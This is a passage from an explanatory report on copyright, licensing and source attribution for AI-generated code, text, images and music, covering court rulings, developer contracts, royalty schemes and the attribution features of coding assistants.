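The match rate matters just as much, and it is less certain than it looks. GitHub still states in its documentation that matches occur in under 1 percent of suggestions, but the figure comes from research done before August 2023, when GitHub (2023) announced the matching feature. GitHub also said then that matches are more common in some uses than in others. A suggestion in 2023 was typically a few lines, whereas an agent may now write whole files, so a rate per suggestion is a poor guide to how many matches a finished program will contain. If the rate were 5 percent and everything else stayed the same, the company would need 183 hours a month,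 more than a full-time job.

The weakest assumption is that 10 percent of matches need a rewrite. Bifolco and colleagues found that 5 percent of links were highly relevant in one set of tasks and 10 percent in the other, but they were searching the web and did not check whether the shared code was protected by copyright. A team that writes mostly standard code might rewrite almost nothing.

### Who can bear the cost

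On the same assumptions, a freelance programmer who accepts 500 suggestions a month would spend about 1.8 hours on matches, the same as each programmer in the company. But some of the work does not shrink with the amount of code. Somebody has to learn how the licences work, set up a scanner and find a lawyer for the rare hard case. If learning the basics takes ten hours, the company can train one specialist for all 20 programmers, which averages half an hour each, while the freelancer has to spend the full ten hours.

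Few programmers start with this knowledge. Sharma and colleagues cite a survey of 574 developers in which only 68 (12 percent) had any formal training in copyright or the legal side of code generation, and 16 of those had received it from an employer. The freelancer also has no colleague who could write a replacement without having seen the GPL file. A large company has more options, such as training an assistant on its own code, but Sharma and colleagues consider this out of reach for most small and medium-sized firms.

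The company has more to lose, however. It has money worth suing for, customers who demand assurances, and a closed product whose value depends on keeping the source code secret. A freelancer who gives away a small program can often comply with the GPL by releasing the program under it. Cohen draws a similar contrast between Stephen King, who might tolerate a one-in-a-billion chance of copying in his next bestseller, and an ordinary person, who might tolerate a one-in-ten chance in a wedding toast. It would be unreasonable to expect both to make the same checks.

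This suggests matching the amount of checking to the planned use. A designer who makes a picture for a friend's birthday card can reasonably stop after reading the name of the photograph. For a poster in every railway station, an hour of checking is worthwhile because reprinting would be far more expensive. The decision is harder for lone creators with a large audience and a small income, such as an illustrator whose self-published book sells unexpectedly well. They face the same legal risk as a professional but lack the support, and a single award at the $750 minimum could wipe out the profit from a modest print run.

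Creative Commons warns that onerous or impractical credit rules can discourage people from legitimate reuse. This could easily happen with the heron picture. The CC BY licence requires little more than a line of small print. But a designer who does not know that, and sees only a warning that the picture resembles someone's photograph, will probably generate slightly different versions until the warning goes away, and the photographer will get no credit.

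## Moving the cost from users to developers and licensing schemes

The programmer and the designer check their sources because an author could make a claim against them. A developer could take on part of that risk by promising to pay for such claims, or by buying permission from authors before anyone uses the system. A court can also hold the developer responsible. None of this requires anyone to name the author, so the heron photographer can remain uncredited even if users save hours of checking.

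### What developers' contracts promise

Consumer contracts leave most of the risk with the user. Under their standard US terms in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave users whatever rights the company had in an output, but neither could pass on rights that belonged to someone else, such as a photographer. OpenAI also made users responsible for ensuring that outputs broke no law. Both companies limited their liability to about $100 or the customer's recent payments, whichever was greater.

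Suno, a company whose software generates songs, lets subscribers generate 500 songs for $10 a month and use them commercially, according to a July judgment against the company by the regional court in Munich (LG München I, 2026). That permission comes only from Suno, so if a song repeats the melody of an old hit, the subscriber still has no permission from the hit's composer.

Developers often give business customers an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover the customer's legal costs if someone alleges that an output infringes. OpenAI and Anthropic both offered one in 2025, with similar exclusions. Neither covered a customer who knew, or should have known, that the output infringed. Both also excluded claims over using an output as a trademark, and claims that arose because the customer had changed the output, combined it with other products or supplied material it had no right to use.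 OpenAI added a condition about its citation and filtering features. Both companies revise their terms, so customers need to check the version in their own contract.

These exclusions could easily apply to the route-planning company. It should have known about the GPL file because of the match report. It also built the lines into its own product, which could trigger the exclusion for combined products. Read literally, that exclusion could cover most shipped code. A large customer might negotiate the clause out of the contract, but a freelancer probably couldn't.

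Even a generous indemnity only pays money, so the GPL file's author could still ask a court to stop sales of the program. The company would then have to replace the GPL code or publish its own source code.

### *GEMA v OpenAI*

GEMA is a German collecting society, which licenses music for composers, lyricists and publishers and passes the fees on to them. It sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos". GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a named song's lyrics were and who wrote them. They had switched off web search in the customised chatbots they used, so the lyrics in the answers came from the model.

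LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (11 November 2025) rejected OpenAI's argument that the users who prompted the outputs were responsible for them. The court treated whoever controls the making of a copy as responsible for it. OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed and trained the models, while the prompts supplied none of the lyrics. OpenAI compared its service to an online radio recorder, where German law treats the user as the person making the copy. The court replied that the models are not recording devices, because they determine what the output contains.

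The court left one exception. Control can pass to the user if the user "provoked" the output (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). Someone who pastes in half a song and tells the chatbot to continue it word for word might fall within this exception.

The prompts in the *Suno* case were much more detailed. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the complete original lyrics, the title and a musical style, and submitted the same prompt for "Atemlos" 176 times. The court still prohibited Suno from producing the resulting versions. That claim concerned the music, and the prompts specified no melody, harmony or rhythm. A user can therefore write a long prompt without supplying the musical material that the system copies.

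In the OpenAI judgment, the court also found that four lines of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", reproduced in one of the outputs, were original enough for copyright even though they total only 15 words.

An accurate credit would probably not have helped OpenAI. The court ruled out the quotation exception because it thought a language model cannot use a quotation to discuss a work. GEMA also complained that ChatGPT had breached songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. Meese notes that this was the one part of the claim that the court dismissed, so OpenAI has to pay damages only for the copying.

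OpenAI must also disclose its revenue from the infringing uses, and each further violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000. According to Euronews (2025), a spokesperson said the decision covered only a limited set of lyrics and did not affect the millions of people in Germany who use OpenAI's technology.

Neither Munich judgment is final. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the music site laut.de, said on 31 July that the OpenAI appeal was still pending, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, an undated case page, lists the appeal as before the Munich Higher Regional Court. If the ruling is upheld, it will mostly protect people who read lyrics in a chat. Someone who prints them on a mug makes new copies, and no such user was a defendant. In the EU dispute over news articles, Szpunar likewise places responsibility mainly on the provider.

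### Licences bought in advance

A developer can avoid such disputes by buying permission beforehand. GEMA says in *Europe's first AI policy lawsuit* that it already offers AI providers a licence. Meese reports that GEMA wants fees for training, for outputs and for what users later do with the outputs, such as putting them online.

Users would benefit most from a licence that also covers their use of the model's output. A licence for training alone makes the developer's copying lawful, but a designer who publishes a near-copy of a protected work would still need permission. A business should therefore ask whether the licence extends to customers before relying on a developer's statement that it trained a model on licensed data.

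Advance licensing works best for small, known collections, according to a 2024 analysis by the economist Joshua Gans, summarised in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026). If a model is trained on such a collection, the developer can negotiate with the owners, and copyright protection improves welfare. If a model is trained on much of the web, there are too many owners to negotiate with beforehand, so Gans suggests allowing the training and letting owners who suffer harm claim compensation afterwards.

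Collective licensing reduces the number of negotiations because one society represents many authors, but the society must still hold the right permissions. In the two Munich cases, GEMA signed extra agreements with the lyricists, composers and publishers to remove doubts about its rights. For the six songs in the *Suno* case, this took from September 2024 to October 2025. A daughter, a former manager and a son signed for two of the creators, and GEMA had no such agreement with one co-composer. That is a lot of paperwork for six songs, but a society has to do it only once, while thousands of users would each have to repeat it.

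An ordinary collective licence covers only the works that a society's members have entrusted to it, so the designer would still have to find out whether the heron photographer was a member. Some European countries address this with extended collective licensing, in which a representative society's licence also covers non-members unless they opt out. This makes the licence far more useful to users, but an author who has never heard of the society may not know to opt out.

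Licence fees may not reach authors either. Wührl and colleagues point out that some publishers license work to AI companies without the creators' consent. A contract that requires credit doesn't guarantee it. Geddes describes ChatGPT misattributing articles from its licensed partners.

### Payment for each use

Some companies want to pay publishers for individual answers instead of a whole collection. ProRata, a start-up with an AI answer service called Gist, promises publishers half of the revenue and divides it according to how much each one contributed to an answer. If an answer earns 10 cents and ProRata's software credits one newspaper with 60 percent of it, the newspaper receives 3 cents. Contributions are easier to measure for retrieved articles than for training data, but the newspaper still has to trust the software's estimate.

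The Shapley value, a method from game theory, is one way to calculate such shares. Wührl and colleagues cite a proposal by Wang and colleagues to use it to compensate creators. Each source's payment is based on the value it adds when it joins a collection, averaged over every order in which the sources could join.

Suppose source A alone is worth $60, source B alone is worth $40, and the two together are worth $80 because they overlap:

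| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | $60 | $20 |
| B, then A | $40 | $40 |
| **Average** | **$50** | **$30** |

The payments add up to $80. Paying each source only what would be lost by removing it would give A $40 and B $20, leaving $20 unpaid. A would also get nothing if someone else published an identical copy, the same weakness that influence scores have with repeated facts. The Shapley value avoids this problem by dividing the value of overlapping material among the sources that share it.

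However, the method also rewards duplication. Suppose A's owner submits the same work twice, so that there are three sources and six possible orders. B comes first in a third of the orders and adds $40. In the rest, at least one copy of A comes before B, so B adds only $20. B's average falls to $26.70, and A's two copies together receive $53.30. A's owner has gained $3.30 from B without adding anything useful.

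With ten copies, A's owner would receive about $58.20, and no number of copies could raise that total above $60, the value of A alone. A payment system could merge exact copies before dividing the money. Light rewrites would be harder to handle because software would have to distinguish disguised copies from independent reporting of the same facts.

Computing the payments is a bigger obstacle. Twenty sources can be combined in 1,048,576 ways, and an exact calculation for training data would require training a separate model on each combination. Any real system would have to estimate each source's contribution, so authors' income would depend on methods that still make many mistakes.

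### How a developer can lower the payments

Estimates can also be wrong in ways that favor the company that pays. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FU-AUTHOR* with a model of four parties. Authors own some of the training texts, a developer trains and runs the AI model, users receive its outputs, and an independent attributor decides which texts influenced those outputs. The developer pays for authors' texts but not for texts that are free or that it already owns. At each sampled point in an output, the attributor ranks all the training passages by influence, and the payment is split equally among the top 1,000.

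Keating and colleagues assume an unusually honest system. The developer cannot alter the texts, see the attributor's method or submit a different model for inspection. It can only continue training its own model. They tried two ways of doing so:

1. The developer trains the model further on the authors' texts.
2. The developer does the same and also makes the model partly forget the free texts.

Both methods lower the authors' payments because common influence scores depend on the size of a passage's gradient, which shrinks as the model learns the passage better. Extra training on a novel can make it look less influential, while making the model forget a free text can move that text's passages up the ranking and into the paid positions.

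The experiment used a small model with about 11 million parameters and 20 popular books from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright texts. In each of five rounds, the researchers treated 15 books as belonging to authors and five as free. They measured influence with two methods, TRAK and LoGra:

| Version of the model | Authors' share of $1 (TRAK) | Authors' share of $1 (LoGra) | Next-character accuracy on authors' books |
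|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $0.72 | $0.72 | 68% |
| More training on authors' books | $0.65 | $0.67 | 61% |
| The same, with mild forgetting | $0.47 | $0.61 | 58% |
| The same, with stronger forgetting | $0.26 | $0.60 | 48% |

With stronger forgetting, the authors' pay fell by 62.5 percent under TRAK and 16.7 percent under LoGra. In a separate demonstration, a model trained on a *Star Wars* script and *Romeo and Juliet* kept writing about Luke and the Death Star even as George Lucas's share fell from 45 cents to 10 cents.

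Keating and colleagues say the developer pays authors less while getting more value from their books. As evidence of the extra value, they report that another language model, asked which book a passage resembled, identified the right one more often after the changes (82 percent of the time with stronger forgetting, up from 67). But the altered models also became worse at predicting unseen text from those books. A drop from 68 to 48 percent is severe, and few companies would accept it to save on royalties. The changes that harm prediction less are more worrying because a developer might make them for ordinary reasons and never notice the effect on authors' pay.

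The large gap between TRAK and LoGra suggests that the choice of method matters a lot. Yu and colleagues' correction, which stops well-learned words from losing weight, might reduce the problem, but this experiment did not test it. Keating and colleagues studied only a tiny model and two methods, and they do not claim that every payment system fails this way. Their results are a good reason to test a payment formula against a cost-cutting developer before authors depend on it.

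### How payment can cost creators their customers

Even perfectly accurate payments could change how creators earn a living. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a marketplace that sells creators' pictures and AI pictures. The model has two creators, one better than the other. Each customer's taste lies somewhere between their styles, and an AI system trained on both can match every taste exactly. The platform sets one price for all creators' pictures and another for AI pictures. Creators have costs, and if they leave, the platform can't use their work for training.

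The model compares two policies. Under the first, creators who want to sell on the platform must allow training without compensation. Under the second, creators can refuse, and those who agree split a share of the AI revenue equally.

Without payment for training, the weaker creator stays only if enough people buy that creator's pictures. The platform therefore keeps creators' prices low to protect those sales. With payment, the creator's share of the AI revenue covers the costs of staying, so the platform can raise the price of creators' pictures and steer buyers towards AI. For one of the examples that Luo and colleagues use, their formulas give these results, with incomes per 1,000 customers in the same units as the prices:

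| | No payment for training | Payment for training |
|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' pictures | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Price of AI pictures | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Customers of the weaker creator | 5% | 0% |
| Customers of the stronger creator | 35% | 7.5% |
| Customers who choose AI | 60% | 92.5% |
| Weaker creator's income, before costs | 5 | 76 |
| Stronger creator's income, before costs | 37 | 90 |
| Platform's profit | 429 | 389 |

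The AI pictures have the same quality and price in both columns, so the whole change comes from the price of the creators' pictures. Both creators earn more, though the weaker one no longer sells any pictures. Customers are worse off overall, because creators' pictures cost more and the platform charges the highest price buyers will pay for AI pictures. The gains to creators outweigh the losses to customers and the platform. If the AI system improves enough, the stronger creator loses their remaining customers too.

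In this example the platform would rather not pay, so creators would receive the money only if the law required it. If creators' costs were high enough, the platform would pay voluntarily, because keeping creators through picture sales would become too expensive.

The result depends heavily on the creators' power to leave. With only two creators, losing one damages the AI system. A real picture library may have hundreds of thousands of contributors and would lose little if one left, so it has little reason to protect that person's sales even without a payment rule. A trained model also retains what it learned from a photograph after the photographer closes an account, whereas Luo and colleagues assume that access ends, as it would if a training licence expired. The platform also could not price creators out in this way if they set their own prices.

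The argument is therefore a weak case against paying creators, and more useful as a warning that income from AI is different from a career as a named artist. In the model, creators care only about money, but a photographer who earns more and has no customers may also lose commissions, reputation and the chance to meet the people who like the work.

Luo and colleagues find that payments based on contribution, though more accurate, may fail to keep weaker creators on the platform when their data is much less useful than others'. Equal sharing keeps them there even if their work contributes little to the AI system.

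### Flat fees that need no tracing

The simplest answer to Keating and colleagues is to stop basing payments on influence. Under the kind of blanket licence that Wührl and colleagues discuss, a developer could pay a collecting society a fixed sum per year or a fixed percentage of its revenue, and the society would divide the money among its members. Extra training would not change the amount the developer owes.

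Flat fees would also be less affected by the growth of training collections than royalties tied to each work's influence. Liang and Lu propose that an output should count as infringing a work only if the system could not have generated it without that work. They prove that if highly unusual works are rare enough, almost no output depends on any single work once the collection is very large. If unusual works are more common, some dependence can remain however large the collection grows. Their proposal concerns infringement rather than pay, but a royalty based on the same test could shrink to almost nothing for most authors, even if the collection as a whole remained essential.

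Someone still has to decide how large the fee should be and who receives it. A society could divide the money by sales, by library loans or equally among its members. Each method favours different people, and authors could not learn from any of them whether a particular answer used their work. Flat fees also would not solve the problem Luo and colleagues describe. In their model, any payment large enough to keep the weaker creator on the platform would let the platform raise the price of creators' pictures.

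A flat fee, such as a fixed percentage, also removes one reason for developers to record sources. If they paid per use, they would need to know whose work they used, and they could show users that information. A flat fee may be a good bargain for authors who mainly want money, but it doesn't help those trying to become known.

### Who still has to search for a licence

The arrangements differ in how much checking they leave to the user and in whether anyone names the author:

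| Arrangement | Spares the user a licence search? | Gets the author named? |
|---|---|---|
| **Consumer terms** | No | No |
| **Business indemnity** | Partly, within its exclusions | No |
| **Developer liability, as in Munich** | Only for copies made in the chat | No |
| **Licence for training only** | No | Only if the contract requires it |
| **Licence that includes users' later uses** | Yes, for the works it covers | Only if the contract requires it |
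| **Payment for each use** | Only if it includes permission to reuse | Possibly, since someone has identified the source |
| **Flat fee** | Only if it includes permission to reuse | No |

A licence for later uses would help the festival designer most if it covered every picture the tool might imitate. The designer could then print the poster without looking up who made those pictures. For the CC BY photograph, the licence would remove little more than the need to give credit. If a paid licence waived that requirement, the photographer would be exchanging recognition for money, which some photographers would gladly do and others would refuse.

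The programmer's company has fewer options. Contributors to a GPL project can sell a separate licence that allows their code to be used in closed-source software, but many chose the GPL precisely to prevent such use. A collecting society can sell a licence only if its members have authorised it to do so.

No licence replaces an academic citation, so a lecturer whose university had paid for the lighthouse book would still have to cite the historian.

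## How legal incentives shape the way AI systems show sources

A developer that has bought licences and offered indemnities still has to decide what its system does when an output matches someone's work. The system can withhold the output, show it with a link, or show it without comment. One argument holds that the law pushes developers towards naming as few sources as possible. It has five premises:

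1. Naming a source gives its owner evidence of copying.
2. The name tells the developer and the user that someone may have rights in the output.
3. People who know about those rights face more liability than people who don't.
4. Users prefer outputs that come without obligations.
5. No general duty to credit pushes developers the other way.

Together these imply that a cautious developer should avoid learning where its outputs come from and keep quiet about what it does learn. That describes some current products quite well and others hardly at all. The argument relied heavily on the link between knowledge and liability, which the US Supreme Court weakened in March 2026.

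### Whether a name proves copying

An owner who sues for infringement has to prove copying, usually by showing that the defendant had access to the work and produced something similar. A match report from GitHub's Copilot adds little evidence of either. It gives the address of a public file that resembles the suggestion, but Copilot's software finds that file by comparing the suggestion with an index of public code, so the report shows only that the two match. The owner could show the same thing by putting the two versions side by side. Copilot's access to public code is already known, since GitHub advertises that it was trained on billions of lines of it.

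Naming a source reveals more when the developer keeps its training data secret. Google's *Generating content*, the reference for programmers who build on its Gemini models, explains that a response may include citations for passages "recited" from copyrighted material in the training data. Such a citation comes close to admitting that Google trained on the work. Google offers the feature anyway, so at least one large company considers the risk acceptable.

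The writers who sued Meta over its Llama models alleged the kind of concealment that legal risk might encourage, but the court's fair use ruling did not depend on Meta's motive.

Naming a source probably matters most before any lawsuit, because an author who never hears about a copy cannot complain about it. Once an author sues in the United States, the court can order the developer to hand over training records and output logs. Leaving out the source therefore protects a developer well against a photographer who is unlikely to suspect copying, but much less against a newspaper whose lawyers test chatbots for copied articles.

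### What *Cox v. Sony* changed

For over 50 years, US appeals courts held that a company could be liable for contributory infringement if it knew about someone else's infringement and materially contributed to it. Under that rule, if a developer kept supplying its tool after learning from a match report that a customer was copying protected code, the code's author could argue that the developer had knowingly helped.

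Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, faced the same kind of claim. Over about two years, a company working for Sony and other music owners sent Cox 163,148 notices about subscribers who appeared to be sharing music illegally. Sony pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

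The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026. In the majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Thomas wrote that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement, or that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough to make a provider liable.

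Chatbots and coding assistants have many lawful uses, and *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, concludes that AI developers should not be liable for what users do merely because they know of misuse. *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that the New York Times and the Daily News agreed to drop their claim that OpenAI had materially contributed to infringement by chatbot users. Judge Stein permanently dismissed that claim and the matching one against Microsoft, and refused to let the two newspapers add new theories against Microsoft. The image-generation company Midjourney argued in July that *Cox* also defeats the film studios' contributory claim against it, according to *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed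 In Midjourney AI Case* (Mealey's, 2026).

### Why *Cox* protects AI developers less than internet providers

*Cox* helps an AI developer only if the user is the infringer. Cox's subscribers chose the files it carried, and Cox did not control the computers at either end. An AI developer, by contrast, chooses the training data, and its own servers usually generate the near-copy. If a court decides that the developer made that copy, the developer is directly liable, and Ochoa (2026) notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that direct liability requires neither knowledge nor intent. The Munich court took this view in the case over OpenAI and song lyrics. AEI's *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision* predicts that *Cox* will not affect the lawsuits over training, because those allege that the developers themselves infringed.

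Vicarious liability, a separate risk, applies to a company that can control an infringement and has a direct financial interest in it, even if the company doesn't know about it. An appeals court had already cleared Cox on this point because Cox did not profit directly from its subscribers' infringement. A chatbot company that charges everyone the same subscription could make the same argument, but it has far more control over its outputs than Cox had over the internet.

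A match filter is good evidence that a developer can control its AI system's output. Ochoa quotes the 2001 *Napster* ruling, in which an appeals court said a music-sharing service could be vicariously liable if it failed to use its ability to police its system. By that reasoning, a developer that builds a filter but leaves it switched off risks liability.

| Claim against the developer | What the owner must show | Does knowing the source matter? |
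|---|---|---|
| **Direct infringement** | The developer copied protected expression | Not for liability, but it can raise US damages |
| **Contributory infringement** | The developer encouraged infringement, or the service has no substantial lawful use | Not by itself, after *Cox* |
| **Vicarious infringement** | Control over the infringement and a direct financial interest in it | No |
| **Removal of a notice (section 1202)** | Intentional removal, or distribution after removal | Yes, because the section requires knowledge |

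Lower courts have also let some claims proceed despite *Cox*. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), a law firm's review, describes two cases that survived motions to dismiss. In one, authors allege that Nvidia gave customers scripts for downloading and preparing The Pile, a dataset that allegedly contained pirated books. The judge considered the scripts separately from the larger toolkit that included them and found it plausible that they had no lawful use. An AI company could face a similar ruling if it offered, for example, a button for retrieving the full text of paywalled articles.

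In the other case, a photographer sent Twitter (now X) more than 100 takedown notices, and Twitter allegedly ignored them all. The court distinguished Twitter from Cox, which had at least tried to discourage infringement. That distinction may not last. Ochoa thinks that *Cox*, taken literally, protects even a provider that knows of specific infringing files, unless it takes steps to promote infringement. An automated code match is also weaker than a takedown notice, because it doesn't show that copyright covers the lines or that anyone objects. A letter from the programmer who wrote the date function would be much closer to the photographer's notices.

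*Cox* therefore removes much of a US developer's reason to avoid learning about infringement, and some of its reason to police outputs. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, objected that internet providers now face no realistic risk of secondary liability whether or not they act against infringement. An AI company that expects courts to treat its users as the infringers could conclude the same about its own risk and drop its filter.

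In Cox v. Sony, the majority counted Cox's warnings and suspensions as evidence that it had not encouraged infringement. A developer that shows the GPL licence next to matching code could argue the same, so naming the source may now help its defence slightly.

The user's position has hardly changed, because *Cox* concerns liability for other people's infringement.

### What users want from a source

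There is little evidence about users' preferences, and it is mixed. In *AI license log*, a post on a forum for Google's IDX coding tool, a programmer called the licence notices "annoying" and asked, "am i expected to keep my code riddled with comments?" They also complained that some notices credited outsiders for code already in the programmer's own project. One complaint is weak evidence of what most programmers think, but it shows how a false match can make people resent the whole feature.

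GitHub reported the opposite demand when it introduced its matching feature in 2023. ITPro's *GitHub debuts Copilot tool making it easier to give credit to developers* quotes the company as saying that some people want to learn from others' work, and "still others want to give or receive credit for similar work". GitHub had a product to promote and published no survey, so this too is weak evidence.

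Blocking an output can annoy users as much as a licence notice. In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, Halas describes trying to translate text with Gemini and being blocked by Google's filter for recited passages. Every source the filter cited was Halas's own website. Someone replied that the filter could not be bypassed and suggested changing the settings or trying again. Another user, Daniel, reported the same problem with ordinary legal documents. Both users probably had the right to use the text, but the filter could not detect that.

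People who ask factual questions have a much stronger reason to want sources. Wührl and colleagues cite research finding that about a quarter of ChatGPT queries sought information, and argue that AI companies have a financial incentive to provide attribution if users value it. A link to a news article also imposes no obligation on someone who only wants to read it. The argument is right that users dislike obligations, but not every named source creates one. For example, a programmer who dreads a GPL match may still welcome a link to the documentation.

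### Duties and pressures that favour credit

United States law imposes no general duty to credit sources. Supporters of GitHub defended that position in *Doe v. GitHub*, where the Ninth Circuit refused to treat a missing notice as a removed one. Authors Alliance (2025), a non-profit that represents authors who want to share their work widely, filed a brief about how a broad duty could affect writers. It cites Jonathan Lethem's essay *The Ecstasy of Influence*, which he assembled from about 10,000 words of quotations from dozens of authors, without conventional credit. It also gives the example of someone who records a song at a concert without knowing who the performers are. If the law required that person to add a credit, the credit might well be wrong.

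This is a good objection to making people guess, but it does not apply to a page that a chatbot has just fetched, because the software already has the address. Licences, the EU quotation exception and the UK's rule on Google search impose narrower duties in such cases.

The legal risk of naming the wrong source has fallen a little. In August, Judge Stein dismissed the New York Times's and the Daily News's trademark dilution claims against OpenAI. Ziff Davis dropped its own dilution claims, including the one Stein had allowed to proceed in 2025 over invented articles attributed to Mashable, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

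Licence deals remove one reason to hide sources. On 11 December 2025 Disney announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI and, according to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*, planned to let OpenAI generate content with Disney characters for three years. A developer with such a licence can openly name the owner but may still have no reason to name the people who drew the characters. The companies did not publish the deal's precise terms.

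In the EU, by contrast, the law encourages filters more than secrecy about sources. Szpunar's call for effective safeguards and the Munich ruling against OpenAI both give developers strong reasons to prevent copied outputs, but neither rewards them for crediting sources.

### Blocking copied passages

The simplest filter deletes any output that matches a known work. GitHub added such an option to Copilot in June 2022 (GitHub, *Preview*, 2022). It blocks suggestions that match public code for at least 150 characters, not counting spaces and line breaks. The programmer never sees the suggestion or learns whose code it matched. Having copied nothing, the programmer doesn't have to include a notice, but the code's author gets no credit and loses a possible reader.

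When Google's software flags a Gemini answer as recitation, the response that programmers receive includes a code giving that reason. A similar code covers images. The documentation entry for the text code doesn't specify a number of words or characters, so outside developers can't predict exactly what will trigger it.

Tabnine, another coding assistant, can remove code that matches a file under a non-permissive licence such as the GPL, but it still tells the user which repository the code came from. If the match has a permissive licence such as MIT, which allows reuse in closed products, Tabnine shows the code with a line naming the repository, the licence and the place in the file.

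Codeium's *Code Suggestion Attribution* describes similar filters for the company's own assistant. They hide code that matches files with a non-permissive licence or no licence, but by default they let through code that matches permissively licensed files.

These filters sort matches by how much trouble the licence would cause the customer. The GPL and the MIT licence both require a notice, so a filter designed mainly to credit authors would probably treat them alike. The difference in treatment is some of the best support for the incentive argument, though it concerns the burden of share-alike terms more than that of credit.

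### Showing matches with their licences

A Copilot customer can allow suggestions that match public code and see where that code appears. Copilot logs these details after the programmer accepts a suggestion, so anyone who doesn't open the log may never notice them. In Copilot's chat, the answer ends with a link to the matches. A sample log entry in GitHub's *Find matching code* gives the time, an MIT licence and the address of a file with a sorting routine. If the software finds no licence, the entry shows "NOASSERTION". A hurried reader could mistake that for permission, when the code may have no licence at all.

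Google returns Gemini's citations as data that another company's software can read. Each citation can give the start and end of the borrowed passage, a web address and, for code from a GitHub project, the licence. A company that builds an app on Gemini has to display this information itself, or the app's users won't see the source.

Google describes the trigger for citations in its coding tools only as quoting "at length". *How Gemini Code Assist works* says the assistant then cites the source and may include an open-source licence. If the same content appears on several pages, *Generative Code Assistance* says Google will try to point to "a popular source". This helps readers who want a reliable page but serves licence compliance poorly. If a well-known project had copied the date function without its notice, Google's citation could lead the programmer to the copy instead of the original.

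Showing a match does not satisfy the MIT licence either. The licence requires its notice to accompany the code, and neither Copilot's log nor Tabnine's message puts it there. Tabnine keeps its attribution lines out of the generated files to avoid cluttering them. The programmer has to open the original, copy the notice and keep it with the copied code. Google tells its users, "Complying with any license requirements is your responsibility."

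Both Copilot and Gemini therefore let users comply if they are willing to do the work. If a user doesn't add a notice, the feature leaves a record that they could have.

### Linking to retrieved pages

A system that fetches web pages can link to them without looking for copied wording. When Gemini searches the web, Google returns a list of pages and a second list that connects parts of the answer to those pages, with a confidence score from 0 to 1 for each connection. An app can use the two lists to put a link after each claim.

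The record for a web page contains only an address and a title, with no field for the author or licence. For a picture found through image search, it gives the page address, the image address, a title and the site's domain. A designer could use that to find the heron photograph, but would have to open the page to learn who took it and the terms for using it. A link to a page with the full details may still be enough for a CC BY credit.

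Another field records why the system failed to open a page, such as a paywall. This matters under Szpunar's test for unlawful access because a provider could use these records to show that its system stopped at the paywall. The link itself would not help with that test.

### Choosing and publishing the training data

A developer can also deal with the problem before training by using only permissively licensed material. A near-copy should then not bring GPL terms into a customer's product. Sindlinger and colleagues trained some of their models on openly licensed text, so models of this kind exist at least on a small scale.

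Users of a model trained only on permissively licensed work see nothing unusual. The developer has avoided the licences that cause most trouble for closed products, but MIT and CC BY still require credit, and the model supplies no notice when it reproduces code or text from its parameters. Only material without conditions, such as public domain work, avoids this problem. The approach also depends on accurate labels. If someone uploads a GPL file to a repository marked MIT, the developer will probably include it. Leaving out restrictively licensed work also excludes most modern novels and newspapers, which may be too great a loss for a general chatbot.

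Publishing the whole training corpus, as the Allen Institute for AI does for OLMo, reveals far more to possible claimants than any match report could, although it doesn't name the source of a particular output.

Wührl and colleagues note that several non-profit projects have released fully open training data, while commercial services do not disclose theirs. This is what the incentive argument predicts. They also describe an earlier collection of copyrighted fiction that researchers gathered without the authors' consent and used to train BERT, a language model that Google later built into its search engine. People raised concerns, and by 2021 the collection was no longer available. In the Nvidia case, the surviving claim concerns scripts for downloading an openly documented dataset. Openness carries legal risks, but commercial developers also have an ordinary business reason for secrecy,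 since a rival could copy a published mix of data.

The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Trigger | What the user sees | What it helps with | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocking matches** | About 150 matching characters in Copilot; "recitation" in Gemini | Nothing, or a reason code | Avoids the copy, so no notice is due | Credit, and borrowed ideas |
| **Showing matches with a licence** | The same match in Copilot; quoting "at length" in Google's coding tools | A link and the licence, if found | Lets the user add the notice | The notice itself, and altered copies |
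| **Linking retrieved pages** | The system fetches a page and uses it | A link and a title | Checking claims, CC BY credit, Google's UK duty | Permission, and works known only from training |
| **Permissive-only training** | The licence label at collection | Nothing | Avoids share-alike terms | MIT and CC BY notices |
| **Published corpus** | None, since the data is always open | A searchable collection | Acknowledges use in training | Which works an output drew on |

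A developer can combine several approaches. For example, a coding assistant could train on permissively licensed code, block output that matches long passages of any other code, and show the MIT notice whenever it reproduces an MIT-licensed file. This would come close to meeting the licence's terms, but it would require a larger index and irritate some programmers.

### What a verbatim threshold misses

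Most of these filters look for shared wording. Suppose the lighthouse historian writes, "Harbour towns paid for lighthouses because insurers refused to cover ships that entered unlit ports at night." A chatbot then tells a student, "Insurers would not cover ships entering dark ports after nightfall, so harbour towns built lighthouses at their own expense."

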